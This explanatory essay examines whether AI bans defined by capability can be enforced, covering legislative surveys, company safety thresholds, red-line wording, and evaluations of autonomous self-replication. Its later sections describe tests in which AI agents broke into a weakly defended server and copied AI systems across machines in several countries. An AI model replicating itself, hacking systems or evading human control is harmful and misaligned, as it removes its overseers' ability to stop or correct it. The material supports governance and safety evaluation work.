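# Can AI bans defined by capability, rather than by use, be enforced?

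## What is a capability ban, and how does it differ from a ban on use?

A capability ban forbids making, holding or releasing an AI system because of what it can do. A use ban, like most criminal law, forbids an act, such as fraud or poisoning, and applies to tools only when someone uses them to commit that act. A company could therefore break a capability ban with a system that had never harmed anyone, if tests showed that the system could, for example, copy itself to new machines without human help or coach a novice through building a weapon. Supporters often call such limits red lines, meaning that nobody may cross them whatever the benefit. Whether an authority could enforce a capability ban depends heavily on how AI systems gain abilities, including after release.

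### Models, weights and the software around them

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do. An inspector therefore has to test for a model's abilities rather than infer them from its design.

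Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, usually costs a small fraction of that. A hospital might fine-tune a model to read X-rays. A developer might fine-tune one to refuse dangerous requests, and somebody else might later fine-tune it to comply. Who can fine-tune a model depends on where its weights are. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and the publisher of such an open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

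A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To make it useful, developers add software: tools such as a web browser, a memory for notes, and an agent program, which feeds the model's output back to it in a loop so that it can work towards a goal over many steps. The model and this software together make up an AI system. The same model may fail a task in a plain chat window but complete it with tools and more time, so its capability is less stable than a machine's weight or a chemical's purity. It varies with the software and time available, and with the effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance.

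### One danger, four rules

Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks an AI system for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A legislature could address this danger at four points.

| Rule | What it forbids here | Whom it binds | When a breach occurs | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use ban | Developing a biological weapon, with AI or without | The person who wants the weapon | When that person acts or makes an attempt | Messages, purchases, materials, evidence of intent |
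| Behaviour ban | An AI system's giving such help, whoever asks | The developer or the company running the system | When the system gives the help | A record of the exchange, or a tester who obtains the same answer |
| Capability ban | Making, holding or releasing a system able to give such help | The developer, and anyone else who holds or passes on the weights | When someone makes, holds or releases the able system, even if nobody has asked it anything | A dangerous-capability evaluation, that is, a test of whether the system can do or help with the harmful thing |
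| Proxy threshold | Training a model beyond a limit on something easier to measure, such as the amount of computation | The developer | When the training run passes the limit | Records of chips, running time and arithmetic operations |

Under a use ban, guilt depends on the user's intent, so two people can ask a model the same question and only one of them commits a crime. A behaviour ban restricts what the system does. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight co-authors distinguish unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must avoid even when they would serve a person's legitimate request. They expect use rules to work mainly through penalties after the fact, and behaviour rules through a mix of design duties before release and penalties afterwards.

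If a model could explain how to culture a pathogen but always declines to, it complies with a ban on that behaviour but breaches a ban on the capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the guarantees a country might give its adversaries about its AI, describes what each kind of promise would require. For a country to promise that its systems lack a dangerous ability, developers would have to actively remove or suppress it, since such abilities may arise as a by-product of general progress. A promise that systems have the ability but will never use it depends on reliable refusal, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

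Drafters of a capability ban also need to specify whether it covers the whole system or the model's weights. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three layers at which developers can impose hard limits: the training data, the weights, and guardrails that screen inputs, outputs and actions at runtime. A filter in the last layer can stop dangerous answers, but it leaves the weights as capable as before, so anyone who steals or downloads them gets the ability without the filter. A developer might therefore comply with a ban on the whole system by adding a filter, but that would not satisfy a ban on the weights.

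A proxy threshold avoids these difficulties because it doesn't measure abilities. It is therefore the easiest of the four to check, but also the crudest, since a small specialised model may be much better at microbiology than a huge one.

### The case for acting before release

The main argument for capability bans is about timing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can test a model's capabilities before its release, whereas a use ban applies once someone has misused the model. That delay is tolerable for most crimes but not for an engineered epidemic, and prison may not much deter a person prepared to start one. The case is stronger for open-weight models, because once the weights are published there is no customer account to suspend. A capability ban also covers fewer parties,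 since a small group of companies trains the most capable models, while anybody with access might misuse one.

Advocates also appeal to precedent, but the precedent is weaker than it first looks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI red lines to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. But a landmine has only one function, while a model that can help grow a pathogen can probably also help develop a vaccine. The chemical and biological weapons treaties deal with the same overlap between harmful and beneficial uses by defining the forbidden items largely by their purpose, which makes these treaties closer to use bans than campaigners' comparisons suggest.

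### What legislatures have written so far

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty "middle powers", meaning influential jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. These include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, but not the United States or China. As of 30 July 2026, they had found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety target a use, 24 target a capability, and 13 target an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of intent.

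The capability prohibitions are also weaker than the use prohibitions. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name a way to detect a breach. Of the 24 capability prohibitions, a fifth are binding, or roughly five across all twenty jurisdictions, and two fifths name a way to detect a breach. Ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the prohibition begins. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability.

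These figures count texts, and Schwab and colleagues did not observe enforcement. They left out defence and national-security rules, and they chose their sample for its spread, so it does not represent the world. Their scheme also has no separate class for bans on behaviour, and some of the 24 may be closer to that type. Still, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for an international agreement by the end of 2026, is built around categories of capability, and its drafters would find almost no working national law to copy. The enforceability of capability bans therefore remains largely untested, and their rarity does not show that they fail.

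### The case against: harm depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published on their site AI as Normal Technology, gives the best-known argument against locating danger in the model. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question makes sense only if it specifies where and how people will use the system. Their simplest example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading frame afterwards.

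They apply the same reasoning to pathogens. Most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a developer who wanted certainty would have to make the model refuse all bioengineering questions. They add that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. This last claim is less convincing now, because in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Beneficial and harmful biology still overlap, and *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* lists the dual-use nature of knowledge among its open problems.

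Narayanan and Kapoor's objection was mainly about developers who hoped to train models to refuse bad requests. To do that, a model has to tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, and it lacks the information to do so. A capability ban doesn't require this judgement, because it takes the ability away from both. The drawback is that the vaccine researcher loses the tool.

Whether a blanket refusal is justified varies by ability, depending on how much legitimate use it blocks along with the misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor first offered non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example in a correction to the essay after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who consented. They still defended a blanket refusal to generate nudes as a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas a blanket refusal to write emails would be hard to justify. In both cases the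 model lacks the context to identify misuse, but refusing all emails would block much more legitimate use.

Images of child sexual abuse are the exception they do keep, since that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and here legislators have indeed gone after the tool. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing, software included, that someone made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors need not show that anyone produced an image. They do have to show what the tool was for, which spares them from measuring an ability but probably leaves out a general image model that merely happens to have it. (The section had not come into force by July 2026.)

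The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closer to a capability rule. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate such material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Cobalt, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider is in breach if the system is intended to produce the content, or if that output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system has no built-in safety measures against it. A tester can establish before release whether an output is reproducible. But a system that can produce the content remains lawful if it has adequate safeguards, so the rule combines a capability test with a duty to control how the system behaves.

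Replies to the essay have mostly disputed how broadly its claim applies. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side do not help anyone choose. A law teacher commenting on AI as Normal Technology noted that people can misuse planes and medicines too, and that societies regulate the properties of both. The comparison is partly fair, but those regimes chiefly make products safe in ordinary or slightly careless use, while the essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. The essay's argument is weaker for abilities such as autonomous replication, which may cause harm even if no user intends it.

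A broader version of the objection comes from safety engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson the principle that claims about software's safety are meaningless without the context in which it operates. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses this principle to argue that the capability thresholds in AI companies' own policies provide security, meaning that they enforce a boundary the company drew, but cannot show that the risk from the whole deployed system is acceptable to society. Singhal grants that restricting a model can lower real risk. The criticism therefore rules out treating a passed test as proof of safety, but leaves open whether to ban a particular ability. Singhal also objects that the companies write the thresholds that bind them. A ban with a threshold set by a legislature would meet that objection, if the legislature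 were able to write one.

### What enforcement needs

Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty to report AI incidents is unenforceable unless it has four elements: someone to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. A capability ban similarly needs a definition of the forbidden ability, a measurement that shows whether a system has it, a responsible party and a sanction.

A capability ban is hard to define. Russell and co-authors want red lines to be well defined and measurable, and admit that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is neither, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. But in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A developer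 could then comply with the rule while the danger grew in ways the rule didn't cover.

Enforcing the definition requires a test whose result a court or regulator would accept. For the pathogen case, the natural measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the AI system than without it. Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions, of which two mention testing for uplift, and the great majority of instruments that name any kind of test do not state what would count as failing.

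Identifying who is responsible is simple when one company trains a model and keeps the weights. It is harder when one firm publishes a model, another fine-tunes it and a third supplies the tools it needs to reach the banned capability, since each can say its own contribution was lawful.

Finally, the sanction has to apply to the system as well as its owner, because a fine doesn't remove the forbidden capability. A regulator with the legal power can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, although five of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the survey have no enforcement powers. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so for these models the threat of punishment has to deter developers before release.

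## Which capabilities have been proposed as red lines, and how precisely?

Scientists, campaigners and AI companies have been publishing red lines for AI since 2023. They largely agree on the dangers, and often name autonomous replication, help with weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. They differ much more on what exactly a rule should forbid, and most of their wording would be hard for an inspector to apply.

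### What the main texts would forbid

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing that March. It lists five red lines, three of which are plainly capability bans, since they concern what a system should not "be able to" do. It puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. It also calls for governments to register models above certain compute or capability thresholds, but gives no figures.

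Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company chooses its own thresholds, and a risk beyond the threshold becomes tolerable again once the company has mitigated it, so the promise does not commit them to any particular prohibition.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and the nonprofit The Future Society, lists no red lines in its core text. Its organisers give examples in an FAQ but say they do not endorse any specific line. They sort the examples into uses and behaviours, but they explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. Readers therefore have to judge from each ban's wording whether it targets a use or a capability.

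| Text | What the clause covers | Type of ban |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | Capability |
| IDAIS | Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Capability |
| IDAIS | Consistently misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | Capability |
| IDAIS | Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Behaviour |
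| IDAIS | Substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction | Capability or behaviour, depending on the reading |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks beyond thresholds that each company sets | None of the three: a limit on risk |
| *Global Call* | Developing or deploying systems capable of unauthorised replication or significant self-improvement | Capability |
| *Global Call* | Developing systems that nobody can shut down at once after losing control of them | Capability, though it also depends on the operator's equipment |
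| *Global Call* | Uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Capability, at release only |
| *Global Call* | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Capability or behaviour, at deployment only |
| *Global Call* | Deploying superhumanly persuasive systems that someone uses to manipulate large populations | Capability and use combined |
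| *Global Call* | Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing without human control, mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation, sexual abuse images of children | Use |

The *Global Call*'s examples also apply at different stages. The cyber clause covers only release, so a company that kept a dangerous hacking agent for its own staff would arguably comply. This gap could matter a great deal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

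Drafters can also address the same danger with a different type of ban. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed-door discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. Their red line on weapons was a ban on a behaviour, giving responses that contain information or instructions for making such weapons. For self-improvement, they discussed banning a design feature that lets a system update its own weights while it runs. An inspector could probably check for that feature in the software, but a ban on it would not stop a company from using one model to build the next.

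### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The leading companies' safety frameworks are worded more specifically, but their thresholds mostly trigger duties rather than prohibitions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once stronger safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added mitigations.

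*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an early 2026 critique of red lines, quotes weapons thresholds from two AI companies. Anthropic's threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's was a model's ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI applied the safeguards for this threshold to one launch without definitive evidence that the models had reached it. A company can take that precaution with its own product, but a regulator that banned a model on such evidence would have to defend the decision in court.

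OpenAI's framework also has a higher level, called critical, which works more like a ban because the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The April 2025 version gave two alternative tests of the critical level for self-improvement: a superhuman research agent, or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An inspector could check the second test by measuring elapsed time, but only after the acceleration had been under way for months.

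A capability threshold can also be hard to tie to a particular model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A regulator enforcing such a threshold would have had no model to test or withdraw, so a ban based on it would have to restrict the company's research programme.

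### The replication clause, word by word

The Beijing statement rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The *Global Call*'s version covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

The IDAIS red line on copying covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A model's weights are a file, so an agent that can run commands on the computer where the file is stored can probably make an exact copy. Whether it can do so depends largely on the permissions its operator has set, so an inspector might find the same model in breach at one company and compliant at another.

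"Authorization" is harder, because permission applies to a particular occasion, not to an ability. A system that can copy itself with an engineer's approval can also do so without it, unless something stops the system. The clause might therefore require developers to build a lock that only a human can open, and an inspector would then have to show that the system can get round the lock. Or the clause might forbid only actual unapproved copying. That would make it a ban on behaviour, and the inspector would need logs of what the system did and records of who approved it, because the system's abilities alone could not establish a breach.

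Both readings leave open what counts as explicit approval. Someone who tells an agent to keep a website running at all costs may or may not have approved extra copies of the agent. A criminal who steals a model and orders it to spread has explicitly authorised the copying, so the *Global Call*'s wording would not cover this case. The Beijing wording would cover it, because it also requires human assistance and the stolen model would be copying itself without help. But that wording could also cover an office agent that, on an engineer's instruction, starts several copies of itself to share a long task.

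It is unclear how large a change "improve" covers. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that the term could include even compiler optimisation, a routine way of making programs run faster. "Significantly" would presumably exclude that, but the *Global Call* gives no measure of significance. Participants in the London discussion pointed out that companies already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

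### The weapons clause, word by word

The Beijing statement's weapons clause says that AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" weapons of mass destruction. It also forbids breaches of the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

An inspector needs a baseline to show an increase, and the choice of baseline may decide whether a developer has breached the clause. If people in the comparison group can use AI models already on the market, each new model may add only a little, and these small increases could add up to a large one without any developer being in breach. If the comparison group has no AI, a developer could be in breach for releasing a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download.

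"Substantially" needs a unit as well as a number. If untrained volunteers made half as many laboratory errors with the system but still failed to produce anything, an inspector would find a large increase in ability by counting errors but none by counting successes. "Actors" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify whose ability matters. A system that is little use to a professor may help a student a great deal. The company thresholds are more precise here, because they specify a novice or a person with a basic technical background.

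The word "design" is probably too narrow. Growing a known pathogen requires no new design, but Anthropic's "create, obtain, and deploy" would cover it. The reference to the two conventions may have been meant to fill this gap, but those treaties bind states. What they prohibit also depends largely on purpose, so an inspector would have to prove what somebody intended.

The *Global Call*'s example has the opposite problem. It would prohibit the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons, with no qualifier. Taken literally, that would include translation software. Nobody intends this, so a court would have to supply the missing threshold.

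### Too vague to enforce?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Legislators have found it easier to put numbers on harm than on capability. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an event could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But an inspector can't tell from a test alone whether a model meets that threshold. Someone first has to estimate how a given ability would lead to deaths, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

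Other critics doubt that the *Global Call*'s examples are red lines at all, because the examples have no recognisable trigger. A ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population would have the same problem, because nobody could tell when a developer had breached it.

The organisers reply that the appeal was a first step, and that a technical body could define the thresholds and update them as the science develops. They also argue that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants enforce an acceptable probability of catastrophe, even though they could have chosen one ten times higher or lower. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, and speed limits work the same way, but it is less convincing on measurement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that aviation and nuclear engineers can specify most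 of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system.

### Already crossed, or moved

*Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that developers have already crossed several proposed lines, and that the response each time was to argue about definitions. One example is letting AI agents act freely online, which earlier proposals treated as off limits and companies now sell as a product. Another is helping novices with chemical weapons, a risk it accuses companies of neglecting in favour of biology. A reader objected to this second example because such weapons still require controlled materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, but the author disagreed.

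On autonomy, the essay quotes Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so that these tests could no longer help rule out the next level of autonomy. This does not prove that the model had reached that level, so whether a ban would apply depends on who bears the burden of proof. The model stays legal if the regulator must prove the capability, but if the developer must prove its absence, as IDAIS proposes, the developer would need other evidence.

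Another reader replied that murders do not make criminal law pointless. The author agreed that red lines are valuable if someone enforces them, but thought that each line people draw and then ignore weakens the next one.

Companies have also changed their own thresholds. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially different one that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, and it lists four further versions up to July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Some of these changes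 may be improvements, and a fixed rule would soon be outdated in such a fast-moving field. But because the policy is voluntary, the company can rewrite the thresholds it has to meet.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

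These scores rate the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Still, a law that copied the companies' thresholds would be just as vague. Companies may also have a reason to stay vague, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

### AI researchers divide over red lines

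In the interview study, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers were split over whether red lines were a good response, even though Field and colleagues had defined a red line fairly loosely, as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

Participants raised problems of enforcement and timing, as well as the worry that a concrete line may stop matching the danger it is meant to prevent. A researcher at a leading company expected verifying developers' compliance to be "a nightmare". Some thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another participant pointed out that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while one drawn too late would be useless when needed. A former company researcher called red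 lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their appeal is that a crude rule leaves less room for favouritism or excuses.

Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. The sample was small and not random (25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part), so the split is weak evidence of views across the whole field. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

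### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would avoid having to identify the exact moment when self-improvement becomes dangerous. He describes AI-assisted AI research as a spectrum, from routine work that companies have done for years, such as using models to write code that filters data, to models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he calls dangerous and ill-advised. Under his proposed law, the developer of a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

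This is a temporary use ban with a capability trigger. The regulator would need to prove that a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors and that the company used it for forbidden research, but not that the model can improve itself. Both require judgement. "Significantly greater" has no numerical threshold, although OpenAI's leaders on the same day suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one possible yardstick. An inspector would also need to see the company's internal records and distinguish capabilities research from safety research and ordinary programming, which often use the same code. Amodei's outline includes embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's, who would be well placed to do this.

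Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day pause absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a loss of human control, and that nothing advances during the pauses. Six 14-day pauses would then delay the catastrophe by 84 days, while the proposed legal minimum would delay it by roughly 12 to 18 months. His deeper objection is that Amodei will not adopt the longer pause without guarantees that competitors will too. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should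 take any chance to delay that outcome, unconditionally.

The calculation matters less to someone who doubts that catastrophe is the likely outcome. For them, a pause is mainly useful because it lets evaluators examine a model before it helps shape its successor, though two weeks is not long for that either. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

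### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to meet in Geneva in July, would set out clear and verifiable lines in an outcome document. The campaign's account of its progress lists six workshops, contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and supportive statements by political leaders, but no red lines that states have adopted. It still describes the Geneva meeting as upcoming.

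By early December there was no sign of the agreement the campaign had asked for, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Even the organisers' final steps for 2026 were more modest than their headline demand. They envisaged either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch talks on a binding treaty. Either would have started the work of defining the red lines, and research groups have already drafted treaty texts for that work.

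The campaign's workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But participants in the London discussion, which The Future Society helped organise, broadly agreed that a universal treaty was not the most practical route. They preferred to build red lines gradually into government purchasing, sector rules and existing law, and many warned that the lines could remain purely symbolic without technical verification.

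## How can autonomous replication and self-improvement be measured?

An evaluator can test autonomous replication directly by telling a system to copy itself and watching what happens. Evaluators have to look for self-improvement in how fast a company's models get better, because there is no single event to watch. Most of the evidence is in the company's private records.

### Four steps, scored separately

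To spread beyond its developer's control, a system would have to obtain money or computing power, get its own weights, start a copy on another machine, and keep it running when somebody tries to remove it. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for these steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives examples of the tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

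Evaluators score the steps separately partly for safety, since a realistic test of the whole chain would require letting an agent commit fraud and break into strangers' computers. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to make tests of the most dangerous abilities fully realistic. Separate scores also give earlier warning, because on a test of the whole chain, a system that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that fails at the first.

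The drawback is that separate scores are not enough to work out how often the whole chain would succeed. Suppose a system completes each of the four steps 60% of the time, and success at one doesn't affect the next. It would complete all four in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of attempts. If its scores were instead 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but it would complete all four in only about 6% of attempts. A real agent might do better than this, because it can retry or find a way round an obstacle, or worse, because things can also go wrong between steps.

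Scoring rules make the numbers even harder to interpret. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task groups. But that score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score about 52%, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. Allowing ten attempts may be reasonable for opening an account, but not for a step where one failure alerts the defenders. AISI itself cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

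### The Fudan claim

Before RepliBench appeared, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two models could already replicate themselves. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, placed Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in an agent program and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if the model, without human help, produced a separate, working copy with the same functions as the original. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model ever refused.

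The systems had a considerable head start. Each one's working folder already held its own code and weights, and the machine was powerful enough to run two copies at once. No system had to earn money, find a computer, steal weights or hide. What remained was still a real task, sometimes of more than 30 steps, in which the system had to understand how its own software fitted together and start every part of it. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake. (The team's first experiments had used two machines on a local network, and there too a system copied itself successfully.)

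Google and OpenAI had tested stronger models and reported that they could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' methods but improved the agent program, for example by having it plan three steps ahead. Better elicitation may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but differing definitions probably explain more. The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argued that other evaluators had scored subtasks, while the group had tested the whole task. But the group's version of the whole task still began with a machine the system could already use.

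Uuk and colleagues rated the Fudan work and RepliBench equally valid, judging that both measured what they set out to measure, though they had reservations about coverage and realism. They rated the overall evidence "speculative" because the Fudan results supported the claim that models can replicate and the RepliBench results counted against it. Both results can be true, since a system may be able to copy itself on a machine it already controls but be unable to obtain a machine. An inspector applying the Beijing red line on copying could therefore find the same 2024 model in breach using the Fudan test and lawful using RepliBench.

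Evaluators still define replication differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only copies that a system deploys on other machines or clusters, which would exclude the Fudan trials on a single device.

### Testing more of the chain in 2026

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined more of the steps in a single test. They told each system to break into a server, copy a complete AI system onto it and start that copy. The server had one deliberate, easily exploited weakness and no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

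Success rates rose steeply from one model generation to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one data-centre processor, also reached 33%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave that model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies then copied themselves to machines in Finland and India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

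The test also revealed a failure that separate scores could have hidden. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 model gained full control of the server in 64% of runs, but the helper agent it launched found the model files in only 26%. But some agents, unprompted, made a step easier than the researchers had planned by downloading the weights from a public website instead of copying them across.

In these tests, the Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. A clause about systems that copy "themselves" might not cover that. Air and colleagues' success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in only 15% of all 82. For a capability ban, the relevant figure is the higher rate that excludes refusals.

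The table compares the help that systems received in each test.

| Test | Obtaining a machine | Getting the weights | Starting the copy | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, main trials | Supplied | Supplied in the system's own folder | Tested on the same device | Checked only that the copy was running at the end |
| RepliBench | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately | Tested separately |
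| Air and colleagues | Tested against a weak target | Supplied on the starting machine, but the agent had to find them | Tested on another machine | Not tested |

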